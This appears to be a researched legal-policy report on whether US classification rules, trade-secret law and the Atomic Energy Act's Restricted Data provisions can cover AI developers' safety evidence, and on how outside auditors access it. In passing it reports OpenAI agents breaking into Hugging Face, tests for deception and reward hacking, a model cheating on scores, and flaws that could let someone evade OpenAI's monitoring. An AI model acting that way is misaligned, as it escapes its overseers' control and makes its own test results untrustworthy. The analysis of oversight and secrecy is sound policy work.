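# Government Classification Rules and AI Developers' Confidential Safety Evidence

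## Confidential safety evidence, outside reviewers and the rules of secrecy

Safety evidence is the material that shows how dangerous an artificial intelligence model is and how well its developer has safeguarded it. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, a few private companies hold most of this material, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They protect it as trade secrets, mainly through contracts and limits on who can see it. Governments protect their own secrets under classification rules written for information that the state owns, produces or controls. Whether those rules can apply to a private company's test results became a practical question in 2026, when outside reviewers (people or bodies that the developer does not employ) began working inside the companies and reading material that could help an attacker as well as a competitor.

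### What the evidence consists of

Safety evidence comes in roughly five kinds:

- Test results, such as those of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. These check a model for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of them by that research lab's staff.
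- Incident logs, such as the records of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, counts that episode as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Internal risk reports, such as the 61 pages on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system that the company received from METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits. The public got only a broad summary, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* recounts.
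- Descriptions of defences, such as the threshold at which a safety filter blocks an answer.
- Access to the model itself, for example to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Some material is safety evidence even though nobody produced it for that purpose. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes training data among the things a reviewer may need, because the data give clues to the dangerous skills a model may have learned. An estimate of how much dual-use text (text with both peaceful and harmful uses) got past the developer's filters is a safety finding, but a rival can also learn from it something about how the company builds its datasets.

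### Three reasons for withholding it

The most familiar reason for confidentiality is commercial value. A developer that has found a better way to select, filter and mix training data loses its lead if competitors copy the method. Even quite narrow access can reveal valuable information. For example, a reviewer who sees log-probabilities (the odds a model assigns to each possible next fragment of text) can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

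Developers withhold other material for security reasons. A list of prompts that defeat a safety filter, a plan of the filter's architecture, or a description of the locks and monitors around the model saves an attacker the work of finding weaknesses.

The remaining reason is that some content is hazardous in itself, no matter whose defences it describes. If a test shows that a model can guide someone through a step in making a pathogen more harmful, the test transcript may contain that guidance.

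Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed evaluation transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and developers compete on it. A transcript of one biological test could therefore contain hazardous information, a trade secret and a security flaw, and a rule that gives the whole file the same protection will protect some parts too much or too little.

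Among a developer's reasons for secrecy, only security and hazard resemble those of states. Governments hide weak points in their defences and the design of weapons because disclosure could harm the public, whereas a leaked training recipe primarily harms the company that wrote it. The distinction is less clear when the likely thief is a foreign state, since a government may then regard the company's technical lead as a national asset, but the developer's motive is still commercial. Companies may also want to protect their reputations. Charnock and colleagues list embarrassment over a model's behaviour among the risks a company takes when it opens up, but reviewers should not accept this as a reason for secrecy.

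Companies do not always say why they are withholding information. The terms of one review at OpenAI let the company withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", a phrase that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes critically. An outsider who learns only that OpenAI withheld something cannot tell whether disclosing it would have endangered the public or helped a rival.

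### Classification, clearances and trade secrets

Classifying information means officially determining that it needs protection for national security. In the United States, only an official with written authority can make the original decision, and the information must pass a four-part legal test. The official marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage disclosure could do. A company cannot classify information on its own authority, however dangerous it is. People who disclose classified information without permission can lose their access and their jobs, and some disclosures are crimes. The main offences under the Espionage Act carry up to ten years in prison. Leaked information stays classified until an authorized official declassifies it.

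A security clearance is a government agency's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. The agency first looks into the person's background, including finances, foreign ties and criminal record. People can't apply on their own, because a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them. Before a cleared person can see specific information, the executive branch must also find a need-to-know, meaning that the person requires the information for a governmental function. If a holder breaks the rules, the agency can suspend or revoke the clearance, and the holder may also be prosecuted. Neither a clearance nor a need-to-know gives the holder a right to read a private company's files.

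A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In effect, the owner decides what to treat as a trade secret by restricting access, marking documents and requiring non-disclosure agreements. No official approves the decision beforehand, and a court examines the claim only if there is a dispute. If someone takes or wrongly discloses the secret, the owner can sue for damages and ask a court to stop further use. Deliberate theft can also be a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. But the protection does not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently, and it generally ends once the information becomes public.

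For outside review, the most important difference between trade secrets and classified information is who can authorize disclosure. The owner of a trade secret can show it to anyone, on any terms they both accept. A developer could give METR its full internal test reports under a non-disclosure agreement, for example. If the government had validly classified those reports, the developer's consent would no longer be enough, and a reviewer would need a clearance and a need-to-know to read them.

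### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

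The commitments were given dates later, after the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, Faisal (2026) notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing the December hiring deadline.

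The public record has very little on what these auditors will be allowed to read. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary of the one-page text, describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the controls work but gives no terms of access. Neither it nor CNA's account of the December meeting mentions a security clearance. The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Kumari explains in *US AI accord*; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories left open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the text does leave both questions open.

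The government may still want clearances, even though they have not been mentioned. The task force's leaders include the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose office routinely works with classified information. Some audits may also become mandatory. Crowell & Moring point to a new California process for validating AI auditors, safety audits in Illinois and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent third-party evaluation.

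### What reviewers see in practice

Until recently, reviewers saw little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues, surveying the public record in January 2026, found that reviewers could usually send prompts and read the answers but not look inside the model, and that they had days for work that needed weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one case, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict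 the company's own results, and METR could not check this against those results.

The paper sorts the possibilities into three access levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the reviewer can do with the model | Examples of what the reviewer learns about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read answers, including from versions with fewer safeguards | Which topics the developer left out of the training data; assertions about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
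| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain the model on chosen examples; see log-probabilities | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change the model's internal states | Full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for developers and AL3 experimental. At the time of writing, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They relied only on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given government testers some of the more sensitive material. The UK institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, received details of safeguard architecture and known vulnerabilities.

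Outside reviewers gained deeper access in the second half of 2026. On 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work from its offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own conclusions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other reviewers get less access. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio does narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish.

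OpenAI has kept tighter control of its evidence. In the pilot that led to the 61-page report, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. On 16 November the company announced longer assessments by four organisations. It linked these to its commitments under the accord, so they are the best indication so far of what an auditor at OpenAI might see. Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI says it may share model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other resources. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions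 and limits of its work.

Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

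The companies impose all these limits privately, through contracts, supervised rooms, approved contacts and redaction, and the published accounts mention no government clearance. CNA reports that the companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Agencies investigate people for clearances to decide who may see classified information, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone has classified the material in these reviews. A clearance can still look like a remedy, because the state has already investigated the person who holds it. Can the government classify a developer's safety evidence? And if the evidence stays unclassified, what does clearing its readers achieve?

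## What the US classification order covers

Whether the US government can classify a developer's safety evidence depends mainly on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order sets rules for federal agencies on who may classify information, what kind of information qualifies and how long it stays secret. It applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A report that a company writes for itself about its own model does not qualify, however dangerous the contents. It is less clear whether the report qualifies once the company shows it to officials or sends them a copy.

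### The four conditions

Under section 1.1(a), information must meet four conditions before anyone can classify it:

1. The person who makes the decision has original classification authority. Only the president, the vice president, certain agency heads and officials who hold a written delegation can classify information for the first time.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
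3. The information concerns at least one of eight subjects, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or the weaknesses of infrastructure.
4. The official has reason to expect that unauthorized disclosure could damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

All four conditions must hold. An official cannot classify a file that fails the second condition, however much harm it could do, or a government file if nobody can describe the harm. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified, but this instruction doesn't give anyone a right to go to court.

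President Obama signed the order in December 2009, and it is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees classification, cited it as the reason for its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) treated it as the governing order on declassification. The regulations that implement it, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions*, still referred to it in August 2026, and press coverage up to early December mentions no replacement.

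A president could, however, quickly rewrite the second condition to cover more company information without asking Congress. Executive orders govern classification almost exclusively, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a statute protects. A court might still limit how far the new wording could bind a private company.

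### Information that the government owns or has produced

The second condition also appears in section 6.1(t), which defines "information" as knowledge or documents that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls. This definition affects every other rule that uses the word. Section 5.5, for example, provides for sanctions against people who disclose properly classified information, and a document outside this definition cannot be properly classified.

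Ownership is fairly easy to check. A developer that tests its model with its own staff and computers owns the results. If it sends a copy to an agency, the agency may own that copy, but the developer still owns the trade secret unless a sale or contract transfers it.

The government produces information when its own employees create it. If a tester at CAISI runs a private company's model and writes down what happens, the government has produced the notes even though it doesn't own the model.

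Information produced "for" the government includes work that an agency commissions. The order's definition of "records" supports this, because it includes files that a contractor, licensee, certificate holder or grantee creates or keeps, if the contract or other agreement puts them under the sponsoring agency's control.

The order is less clear about reports that officials request from a developer without a contract or payment. "For" could mean "at the request of", in which case the government could classify much voluntary correspondence. It could also mean "on behalf of", which is closer to the definition of records. The narrower meaning seems better because a company that answers a question about its own product is normally acting on its own behalf, but the order does not define "for".

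### What counts as control

Section 6.1 has 47 definitions, but none for "control". The previous order, Executive Order 12958 of 1995, defined it as the authority of "the agency that originates information, or its successor in ..." to regulate access to the information. This definition appears in *Exemption 1*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press for people who request government records.

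The Obama order left the definition out, but the Information Security Oversight Office put it into the regulations. The definition appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) and was still there in August 2026. Another federal regulation, available on FindLaw, repeats the wording and cites the oversight office's version.

Taken literally, the definition means that an agency controls only information that it originated or inherited from the agency that originated it. Under this origination reading, a developer could send its own test report to an agency without giving the agency any power to classify it. The alternative is a possession reading, under which an agency controls whatever information it holds, no matter who wrote it.

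The best argument for the origination reading is that it follows the only general definition now in force. It also distinguishes holding a document from having authority over it. If a company gives an agency a file on condition that the agency shows it to nobody else, the agency holds the file, but the company still decides who can read it.

However, the reading fits badly with other parts of the order. An agency that originates information has normally also produced it, and the second condition already covers information the government produces, so "control" would add almost nothing. The order also allows officials to classify foreign government information, including material another country shares in confidence. No US agency originated that material, and the United States will often not own it. It can then satisfy the second condition only if "control" extends to some information agencies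 receive from others.

The definition of a "confidential source" contains a similar hint. It covers any individual or organization that gives the government national security information and expects confidentiality in return. A company could fit that description, although the order mentions such sources only under the subject of foreign relations.

The courts have dealt with the question in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. Exemption 1 of the act lets agencies withhold properly classified records. In *ACLU v. Department of Defense*, the American Civil Liberties Union wanted documents about the capture, detention and interrogation of several "high-value" detainees. It argued, among other things, that the government had no authority to classify what it had learned from the detainees' own observations and experiences.

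The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in 2011. It used the old definition of control, which referred to the originating agency, but it didn't treat the detainees as the relevant originators. The court said the source of the information had "no relevance" to whether the government controlled it (quoted in Reynolds, 2011, *D.C. Circuit Decision in ACLU v. Dep't of Defense*). The government held the documents and would keep its authority over them even if it released the detainees. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court relied on the government's "exclusive authority to regulate access" to the documents.

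The ruling helps an agency that wants to classify information from a private source, but its facts differ greatly from those of a company report. Government interrogations generated the documents, so the court could have reached the same result by finding that the government produced them. A developer writes its report before any official is involved, keeps the original and usually sets terms for the use of the agency's copy, so the agency's authority over access is not exclusive. The case therefore gives some support for classifying the agency's copy but very little for classifying the company's original.

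Agencies have not used the word "control" consistently either. One CIA rule, *Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines control as ownership of records or the CIA's authority under a statute or privilege to regulate access to them, and does not require the CIA to have originated them. A Defense Department official's court filing, *Declaration in Support of Government Motion for Summary Judgment* (Lietzau, 2011), came closer to treating control as possession. The department had mistakenly given the ACLU two copies of a classified document about a detainee, and the filing described the government's control as if the mistake had interrupted it. That makes sense if control depends on who has the document, but a mistaken release should make no difference if control depends on who originated the information.

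The most workable interpretation is probably that an agency controls a document if it has the legal authority to decide who sees it. An agency will often have this authority over a copy in its own files, subject to any promises it has made, but rarely over the original on a company's server.

A developer that disagreed with an agency's interpretation of the order would have few ways to contest it. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The attorney general can issue an interpretation, but only an agency head or the director of the oversight office can request one. Freedom of Information lawsuits put the question before a judge, but the plaintiffs want the agency to release its records, while a company might want to keep the agency's copy confidential and remain free to share its own.

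### One report in five situations

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into water plants' control systems without human help. The developer writes a report with the success rates, the steps of each attack and the software flaws the model exploited.

Three of the four conditions are easy to satisfy once the government has the report. An official with the right authority, perhaps at the National Security Agency (NSA), can decide to classify it. Infrastructure weaknesses are among the eight subjects. The official can also describe the damage, since a hostile state could use the same steps to attack American water supplies. The second condition is harder because whether it is met depends on what the company does with the report. These answers are based on the wording of the order, and a court could disagree.

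#### The report stays on the company's servers

The order doesn't apply to the report because the government did not write, commission or buy it and has no authority over who can see it. No official has read it either, so none can describe the damage a leak would cause. An official who hears of the report can ask for a copy but can't classify it without seeing it. The order therefore doesn't stop the company from showing the report to METR or publishing it.

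#### Officials read it on a company screen

If two officials visit the company and read the report on one of its laptops without taking a copy, they still leave knowing its contents. The order covers knowledge as well as documents, but the company still has full authority over its report.

If one of the officials writes a memo about the visit, the government can classify the memo because the government produced it. The company's report remains unclassified even if the memo repeats its findings, and the company might not know that the memo exists. Showing a report on a screen prevents the agency from having a copy, but the agency can still create a classified record of the contents.

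#### The company sends a copy under a nondisclosure agreement

This is where the two readings of "control" lead to different results. The agency can classify the report on the possession reading, but not on the origination reading, because the company originated it. If control means legal authority over access, the answer depends on the agreement. A company that can demand the copy back or veto new readers has kept much of that authority. The case for government control is stronger if the agency may circulate the report within the government as it likes.

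After the ACLU ruling, an agency would have a reasonable chance of defending the classification of its own copy but much more trouble extending it to the company's copy. The company had the information first, and no agency has authority over who reads the original.

The main counterargument is that officials classify information, not documents, and the government's copy and the company's copy contain the same information. This argument has some support in the leak rule: under the order, a leak of "identical or similar information" does not automatically declassify the government's version. But this rule only preserves the secrecy of information that is already classified, and does not extend the government's authority to a document that a company wrote independently.

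The order's sanctions are similarly limited. They apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so they do not cover a developer with no such tie to the government. They do cover a developer with a federal contract, but the sanction is for disclosing properly classified information, and the company's independent copy probably does not qualify.

Classification can sometimes cover what a private person knows. In *Al-Hawsawi v. Biden*, a Guantánamo detainee's case against the government, a protective order covers classified information that the detainee or his lawyer knows, even if it isn't in a document. But a court imposed that restriction in a particular case. A developer's knowledge of its own model does not come from the government, and classifying an agency's file does not put the company under a court order.

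An agency that accepts a company's report without a classification marking can still classify it later, even after a journalist requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, provided that it meets all the usual conditions. After such a request, the agency must decide document by document, and its head, deputy head or senior official for classification must take part in or direct the decision.

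An agency might even try to withhold a report that the developer has already published. In the ACLU case, the requesters pointed to a leaked Red Cross report on the CIA's treatment of detainees. Reynolds quotes the court's reply that the leak of a non-government document by an unofficial source was not an official disclosure. An agency could make the same argument about a developer's published report. It would then have to explain how releasing its copy could do damage when anyone can read the company's version, which would be difficult if the two were identical.

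The developer would also have trouble using the order's procedure for challenging a classification. Only authorized holders, meaning people who meet the conditions for access to classified information, can use that procedure. Employees without clearances could not formally contest the classification of a report they had written.

#### The company writes it under a government contract

If an agency pays the developer to test the model and write the report, the developer has produced the report for the government, which meets the second condition whether or not the government controls it. The classification also binds the company's own copy, because that copy is part of the work it did for the government. Keeping the file on a company computer would not entitle employees to show it to an outside reviewer, and as contractors they could face sanctions if they did.

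This does not give the government control over everything the company knows about the model. The government did not commission results from before the contract or methods the company developed for its own use. The boundary could be hard to draw if the company used one set of experiments for both the agency's report and its own internal risk report. A developer that wants to keep sharing its internal evidence with reviewers would be wise to run the tests separately or specify in the contract which results belong to which project.

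#### An agency merges it with intelligence

In the last situation, the company sends its report to an agency, and analysts combine it with intelligence about foreign hackers who are looking for the same flaws. The government can classify the combined document because its analysts produced it. It must mark which portions are classified and which are not, so a paragraph that repeats the company's success rates could remain unclassified next to a secret paragraph about the hackers. Classifying the combined document does not change the status of the company's original report.

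The company is at risk when information flows back to it. Suppose a cleared member of its security team uses the combined document to write a list of urgent repairs. If the list paraphrases the intelligence, the employee must carry the intelligence's classification markings over to it. This is derivative classification, and it requires no original classification authority. The Knight First Amendment Institute article gives 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, or more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one.

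Government tests could have the same effect. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a June 2026 order for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. If a developer's report quoted classified details of that process, those passages would need the same markings, even if the developer wrote the rest of the report itself.

### Which safety evidence fits the eight subjects

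Government ownership, production or control is not enough if the information has the wrong subject. Section 1.4 lists eight subjects, and some kind of safety evidence could fit each of them:

| Subject | Safety evidence that could fit |
|---|---|
| Military plans, weapons and operations | Tests of a model inside a weapons system |
| Information from foreign governments | Results that the UK's AI Security Institute shares in confidence |
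| Intelligence activities and methods, and codes | Tests of whether a model can break encryption |
| US foreign relations and activities abroad | A report on another state's misuse of an American model |
| Science, technology and economics related to national security | Tests of many dangerous capabilities |
| Government programmes that protect nuclear material and facilities | Tests of whether a model can find gaps in that protection |
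| Weaknesses or capabilities of systems, infrastructure and protection services related to national security | Hacking tests; descriptions of defences around a model |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Transcripts of biological or chemical weapons tests |

Courts tend to interpret the subjects the order covers broadly. One court accepted that every photograph and video of Osama bin Laden's death and burial concerned the foreign activities of the United States, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Courts have occasionally wanted more detail, and one sent the FBI's explanation back for further review because it was too general.

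The damage requirement excludes more safety evidence than the list of subjects does. Under the order, national security means national defence or foreign relations, so danger to the public is not enough. A test that shows a chatbot encouraging users to harm themselves is important safety evidence, but it is hard to see how releasing it would damage national defence. The same is true of a test in which a model cheats to get a high score. But if the military used that model to plan operations, an official might argue that revealing the weakness could help an enemy.

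Judges usually give substantial weight to agencies' claims about harm if the explanation is plausible and reasonably specific. In the bin Laden case, a court let the CIA withhold 52 images because it accepted that their release could inflame supporters of al-Qaeda. But in 2019 a federal judge ruled against the FBI because it had not explained how releasing certain passages would harm relations with a foreign country. An official who wanted to classify a developer's safety report would need to connect particular findings to particular harms.

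The order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of results from a foreign government would cause damage, and US agencies must protect those results at least as strictly as the government that supplied them requires. If Anthropic gave test results to the UK institute, and the institute passed its analysis to CAISI in confidence, that analysis could be foreign government information even if a direct submission from Anthropic to CAISI would not be classifiable.

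Officials must also decide how long the secrecy will last. If they can't choose an earlier date or event, the normal period is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. Developers often replace their models within a year, so a ten-year classification could far outlast the model. Ten years might still be reasonable for the steps of a biological attack, which remain dangerous after the model is gone, but it is harder to defend for a filter threshold that the company changed a month later.

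### Reasons that do not justify classification

Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment to any person or organization, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that does not need protection. The ban on preventing embarrassment covers embarrassment to companies as well as agencies.

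The competition rule matters because much safety evidence is commercially valuable. An agency may not classify a developer's training method to keep it from other American companies, but it might classify the same method to keep it from a foreign military if the method met all four conditions. Domestic competitors would then lose access too. The rule therefore restricts the purpose of a classification but does not prevent classifications that happen to help one company.

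The 61-page report on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring could embarrass the company and also help someone evade the monitoring. If an agency had a classifiable copy, the order would let it cite the evasion risk as a reason to classify the report, but not the embarrassment. The agency would still have to consider whether a shorter classified appendix could hold the sensitive details, because the order requires officials to separate them from the rest whenever practicable.

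These bans are difficult to enforce when an agency gives several reasons for classifying information. In one case about Guantánamo detainees, a requester argued that the CIA was trying to hide illegal acts or avoid embarrassment. The CIA had listed five possible harms from disclosure, and the requester disputed only one. The court declined to address the argument about motive because the CIA's claims about the other four harms were reasonable. The appeals court in the ACLU case also held that records of illegal conduct can be classified. An incident log that showed a developer breaking the law could therefore still be classified if the government controlled it and had a separate security reason. Officials who knowingly or negligently classify information in breach of the order can face sanctions, but these come from within the executive branch.

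The order also prohibits classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This could protect research such as general work on how neural networks represent concepts. It gives little protection to a report on whether a particular model can attack water plants, because such a report is closer to product testing than to basic research and is clearly related to national security.

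President Carter's Executive Order 12065 of 1978 gave private researchers stronger protection. Officials could not classify the product of non-government research and development unless the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it or the product used or revealed classified information that the government had previously given to the developer. Obama's order contains no such rule. The omission makes no difference to a report that never leaves the company, because the second condition in Obama's order already excludes it. It matters most for a copy that the company sends under a nondisclosure agreement. Carter's rule would have protected that copy from classification, but under Obama's order its status depends on the meaning of "control".

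### Combined information and the 30-day rule

Individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify such a compilation if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not reveal and that meets the normal standards for classification. Both requirements apply, although the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press guide presents them as alternatives.

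The guide gives an example from the US Army. The ratings of individual combat units' resources were unclassified, but together they would have shown how much fighting power the whole army had available. A court accepted that the government could classify the full set.

Safety evidence could produce a similar result. Suppose five developers each sent an agency a short, unclassified summary of hacking tests on their own model. Together, the summaries might show that every leading model can defeat the same kind of industrial control system, and that none of the companies can reliably prevent this. The agency could classify its combined analysis while the five summaries stayed unclassified.

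The compilation rule does not remove the second condition. METR has examined confidential material at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff might notice a pattern that neither company could see alone. If METR did this work independently, the government could not classify the analysis under this rule, because it would not own, control or have commissioned it. The government could classify the analysis if METR wrote it under a government contract.

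Section 1.3(e) also places a duty on an agency's employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees who lack the authority to classify information. If they create information that they think needs classification, they must protect it as the order requires and promptly send it to an agency with expertise in the subject and the power to classify. That agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

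If a university laboratory with a federal grant to test biological models discovered that a model could guide a user through a dangerous step, it might have to withhold the result and restrict access for up to 30 days after sending it to an agency. The rule applies only to "information" under the order's limited definition, so contractors and grantees have no general duty to submit their private work. A developer with a government contract for office software would not have to submit an unrelated safety report merely because of that contract. An independent reviewer with no federal contract, licence, certificate or grant has no duty under the rule, even if the reviewer believes the findings are too dangerous to publish.

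## Laws that make private inventions and data secret

Executive Order 13526 does not apply to a report that a company writes for itself, but Congress can make private information secret by statute, and has done so for nuclear weapons data and some patent applications. Export control laws limit which foreigners may receive private information, but they do not classify it. Each of these laws could apply to part of a developer's safety evidence.

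### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear weapons information secret no matter who produces it, and calls this information Restricted Data. The Energy Department's definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

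Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, without a decision by any official. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson note in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it covers a weapon design that a student works out without ever seeing a government document.

The Energy Department's own rules are more cautious. The department may classify data that a private party produced without a government contract only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides to do so in writing, according to eCFR. Neither can delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the notice doesn't have to reveal any details.

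The status of private data before the Secretary signs is unclear. The regulations presume that new information within the definition is classified until the department has reviewed it, which fits the born secret doctrine. But under the same regulations the department "may" classify private data, which suggests that it is not yet classified. The second reading fits the rule on private data better. A company would still be unwise to publish a bomb design while it waited, because the criminal penalties come from the Act and do not depend on the Secretary's signature.

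When the department reviews new nuclear information, it considers how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. The department can't classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. It presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are not.

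The Act applies to everyone, including companies and universities. A person who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the country can get up to ten years. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. The rule on private data contains no procedure for compensating the owner. According to the eCFR, the secrecy does not expire automatically, and a leak does not by itself end it.

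### The *Progressive* case

The government tested the doctrine in court in 1979. Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He used publicly available information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that much of the science was public but argued that Morland had combined it in a way nobody had published before.

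In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the magazine from publishing Morland's article while the case continued. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the article contained technical information about a current weapon and the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorized injunctions.

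About six months later, other people published similar information and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then printed the article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that if the government had continued, the Supreme Court might have ruled on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The case produced only a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow. It also showed that an injunction against one publisher does little to protect a secret that other people can work out.

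### A model that designs a weapon

Suppose a developer asks an unreleased model to design a nuclear weapon, and the model gives dimensions, materials and assembly steps. If the design is detailed and correct, the output fits the definition of Restricted Data, even though a machine produced the text and even if all the training data was public.

Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a model would be held liable for such an output. Their estimate seems too confident, because they rely heavily on the *Progressive* case. The law punishes people and companies, not models, and the prosecution would have to show that someone communicated the data. A chatbot that gives the design to a customer in another country is a much clearer case than a test that two employees can see on an isolated computer.

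The prosecution would also need to show that the defendant intended the data to harm the United States or had reason to believe it would. Zhang and Henderson observe that Judge Warren seemed to infer this from the danger of the information. They suggest that prosecutors could also cite developers' public warnings about nuclear risks, such as one Anthropic published in October 2024. Being honest about the dangers of its models might therefore make a company easier to prosecute.

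Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, might also be born secret if anyone can download them and extract a weapon design. If the model stays on the company's servers, they think only its outputs might be secret, because the company can filter them. This distinction depends on how well the filters work, and Zhang and Henderson describe safeguards that developers add after training as "fairly porous".

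A developer often won't know whether a design is correct, and the experts who do know may not be allowed to tell it. The Energy Department bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or commenting on suspected secrets in published material. A developer that wants a reliable answer therefore needs an official arrangement with the government.

### The record of the weapon test

The company's record of the test contains several kinds of information, and they don't all have the same status. No court has ruled on such a record, so the following assessments are based only on the definition:

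| Part of the record | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Transcript with the full design | Restricted Data if the design is |
| An expert's notes on which steps are correct | Probably Restricted Data, even if the steps are public, because the notes confirm them |
| Prompts that got past the model's refusals | Not Restricted Data unless they contain weapon data |
| Score, such as six correct answers out of 20 | Probably not Restricted Data, because it doesn't explain how a weapon works |
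| The decision to delay the model's release | Not Restricted Data |

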